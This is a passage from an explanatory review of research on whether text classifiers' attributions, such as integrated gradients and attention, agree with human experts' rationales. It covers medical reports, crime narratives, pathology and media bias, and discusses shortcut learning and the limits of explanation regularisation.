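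For each classifier, Dürlich and colleagues then read roughly 130 of the relabelled reports with their integrated gradients scores. Some of the text that pushed the output towards "non-serious" had no medical content, including headings that the online form inserts. One such heading, "first reaction after medication:", occurs 5,173 times in the training data, more than 99% of them in consumer reports. References to time, such as "day", "minute" and "sometimes", also tended to count towards "non-serious". Consumers use many of these words more than health workers do, though "minute" is slightly more common among health workers.

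This looks like a shortcut based on who wrote the report. Consistent with this, all four classifiers missed more of the serious reports from consumers, with recall more than 20% lower than for health workers, and the gap remained after the relabelling. But the gap could also arise because consumers describe serious reactions less clearly. Deleting the headings from consumers' reports and rerunning the classifiers would take very little work and would help to separate the two explanations.

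### Guilt in crime reports

In *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020), readers rated how likely a suspect was to be guilty, then highlighted the passages behind their rating. Almost every article had at least five readers. The researchers trained BERT models on the ratings and computed integrated gradients scores, averaged over 20 training runs. Words that readers highlighted more often than chance had higher scores than other words, but a word's score was barely correlated with how often readers highlighted it (0.07).

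The researchers thought the models were probably using different information from the readers, but they couldn't rule out errors in integrated gradients. The readers' highlights may also be unreliable. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, was 0.16 for highlights about the readers' own view of guilt and 0.08 for those about what they thought the journalist believed, although the researchers consider alpha too strict when readers highlight only 15% of the text. The models had also learned very little, with a squared error at most 13% lower than if they had given every article the average rating, so their attributions may have been mostly noise.

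When the model was trained to predict both the ratings and the words readers highlighted, its error on readers' views of guilt fell from 0.0111 to 0.0095. Always guessing the average gave an error of 0.0119. The highlights evidently contained useful information that the model had not learned from the ratings alone. This makes it more plausible that the model and the readers used different words, but integrated gradients may also have misidentified the words the model used.

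### Training on experts' reasons

If experts' marks contain information that the labels lack, developers could use them to train classifiers to rely on better evidence. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, using classifiers that identify from a pathology report which of 69 body sites a cancer started in. Specialists had marked the passages that supported the diagnosis, about 14 words each, and the researchers added these passages to the training data as if they were short reports. The table shows accuracy on new, complete reports for a standard model and for one with an extra attention mechanism for phrases.

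| Training data | Standard model | Extended model |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.900 |
| The same reports and 96,679 rationales | 0.888 | 0.904 |
| The same reports and 96,679 further reports | 0.903 | 0.908 |
| Reports without the marked words | 0.881 | 0.900 |
| Rationales only | 0.801 | 0.780 |

The rationales raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which is within the margin of error. Labelling more reports helped both models more, so Metzner and colleagues recommend it to anyone who wants accuracy. That advice depends on how much work the marking takes, since a specialist who is already reading a report to label it can mark a passage with little extra effort.

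Metzner and colleagues also measured how many of the extended model's top words, scored by attention instead of integrated gradients, fell within the experts' marks. Overlap was highest after training on reports and rationales together. Training on additional reports instead produced similar overlap on one of the model's two attention mechanisms and less on the other. Training on rationales alone produced the lowest overlap. Adding reports without expert marks was therefore enough to produce part of the gain in agreement.

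Classifiers that never saw the marked words in training did almost as well as those trained on full reports, except on rarer cancers. This is the clearest evidence here that a text can hold several sufficient cues. A pathology report may name the organ in several places, and the specialist needs to mark only one. In that case, a highlight outside the marks doesn't indicate a fault. The remaining text could also contain shortcuts, such as details of the hospital, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether a classifier relies on these or on sound cues. Asking pathologists to diagnose the reports with the marked words removed would help.

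*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested whether good rationales help models more than poor ones, using four language models and 14 versions of tasks such as detecting hate speech. The study measured how informative a rationale was by its sufficiency score, then trained the models with a penalty for last-layer attention that departed from the marked words. Average performance improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task version, but the improvement was consistent across training runs in only about ten.

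Sufficiency did not reliably predict where this training would help. In most comparisons, predictions were worse for texts whose rationales scored as most informative than for those whose rationales scored as least informative. This is partly because of how the score is calculated. Lower scores count as better, and the score starts from the full text's probability, so a text whose correct label gets only 0.10 can't score above 0.10. Misclassified texts therefore tend to be among those with the best-scoring rationales. The finding is a good reason not to select rationales by this score, but it doesn't show that good rationales are useless for training. Metzner and colleagues also found that selecting rationales by sufficiency gave inconsistent results.

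Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, used a similar penalty on attention for news sentences that experts had labelled as biased or unbiased. With the penalty, F1 rose from 0.849 to 0.863 for RoBERTa-large but fell from 0.829 to 0.805 for the standard BERT. They also masked the words that experts had marked, restored the activity of up to 30 attention units from the intact sentence, and measured how much of the model's ability to separate the two classes came back. Models whose attributions overlapped more with the experts' marks didn't consistently recover more. The comparison has only eight models, and a poor recovery may just mean that the relevant computation is spread over more than 30 units.

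### Agreement that leaves the classifier unchanged

A penalty on attention can raise agreement without changing what the classifier relies on. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, showed this with a sentiment classifier. They added a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

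The explanation loss measures how far one attribution method's scores are from the human rationale, and λ sets how much that loss counts. Ferreira and colleagues then measured how well other attribution methods agreed with the rationales, including attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of all the layers together to follow information from the tokens to the output. The first three columns give agreement with the rationales on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The last two give F1 on film-review sentences like those in training and on reviews from a different source, Yelp.

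| Training | Last-layer attention | Attention rollout | Gradient times input | F1, film reviews | F1, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 94.3 | 95.1 |
| Agreement forced on attention rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 91.1 | 92.4 |

Penalizing last-layer attention more than doubled agreement as measured by attention scores, but barely changed it on the other two measures. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the classifier's use of other words was hidden in the lower layers, where the penalty didn't apply. Anyone who checked the model with the attention scores would have thought it was working as intended.

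To get agreement across several methods, the researchers had to require a very low explanation loss for a method that covers all the layers. This seems to have changed what the classifier relied on, but it also lowered F1 on every dataset. A drop in F1 would be expected if the unmarked words contain useful evidence, as the pathology reports suggest.

Agreement between highlights and expert judgement loses its value as evidence once developers train a classifier for it. Even without a training penalty for disagreement, agreement can lose that value more slowly if developers try many models or attribution settings and keep the one whose highlights experts like best. Agreement is also a poor goal for researchers who hope to learn something new from a classifier.

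### The case for aiming at agreement

A sound reason and a shortcut often fit the training data equally well. If every patient on amoxicillin in a clinic's records has pneumonia, a classifier that relies on the drug may be just as accurate on those records as one that relies on crackles in the lungs. Someone who knows medicine can predict that the classifier relying on the drug will fail at a dental practice, because dentists prescribe amoxicillin for tooth infections. Experts' marks bring that knowledge into training, and a test on more records from the same clinic can't replace it.

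Some evidence supports this. Kamp and colleagues trained BERT to recognise arguments in texts, and training on rationales multiplied its F1 by 1.14 on topics new to it and by 1.01 on familiar ones. The other three models did not clearly benefit on new topics. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, the penalty on last-layer attention raised average F1 on one set of full-length film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, mainly because fewer training runs turned out badly.

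Agreement can also matter for reasons other than accuracy. The Swedish agency has to apply the legal criteria for seriousness, so a classifier that relies on who filled in the form would be unacceptable even if it were usually right. It might be worth losing two or three points of F1 to remove that reliance.

These arguments show that a classifier should rely on acceptable reasons, which is a stronger requirement than matching an expert's marks. Ferreira and colleagues found gains on new sources with a classifier whose reliance on the marked words had barely changed. These gains support training on rationales, but not the idea that better agreement caused the improvement.

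A developer who still wants to aim for agreement should measure it with an attribution method that wasn't used in training, and confirm it by editing texts, as with the abscess note. Several experts should mark the texts, and cues that only some of them marked should count. Kamp and colleagues found that, for hate speech, training on every word that any annotator marked mostly worked better than training only on the words they all marked.
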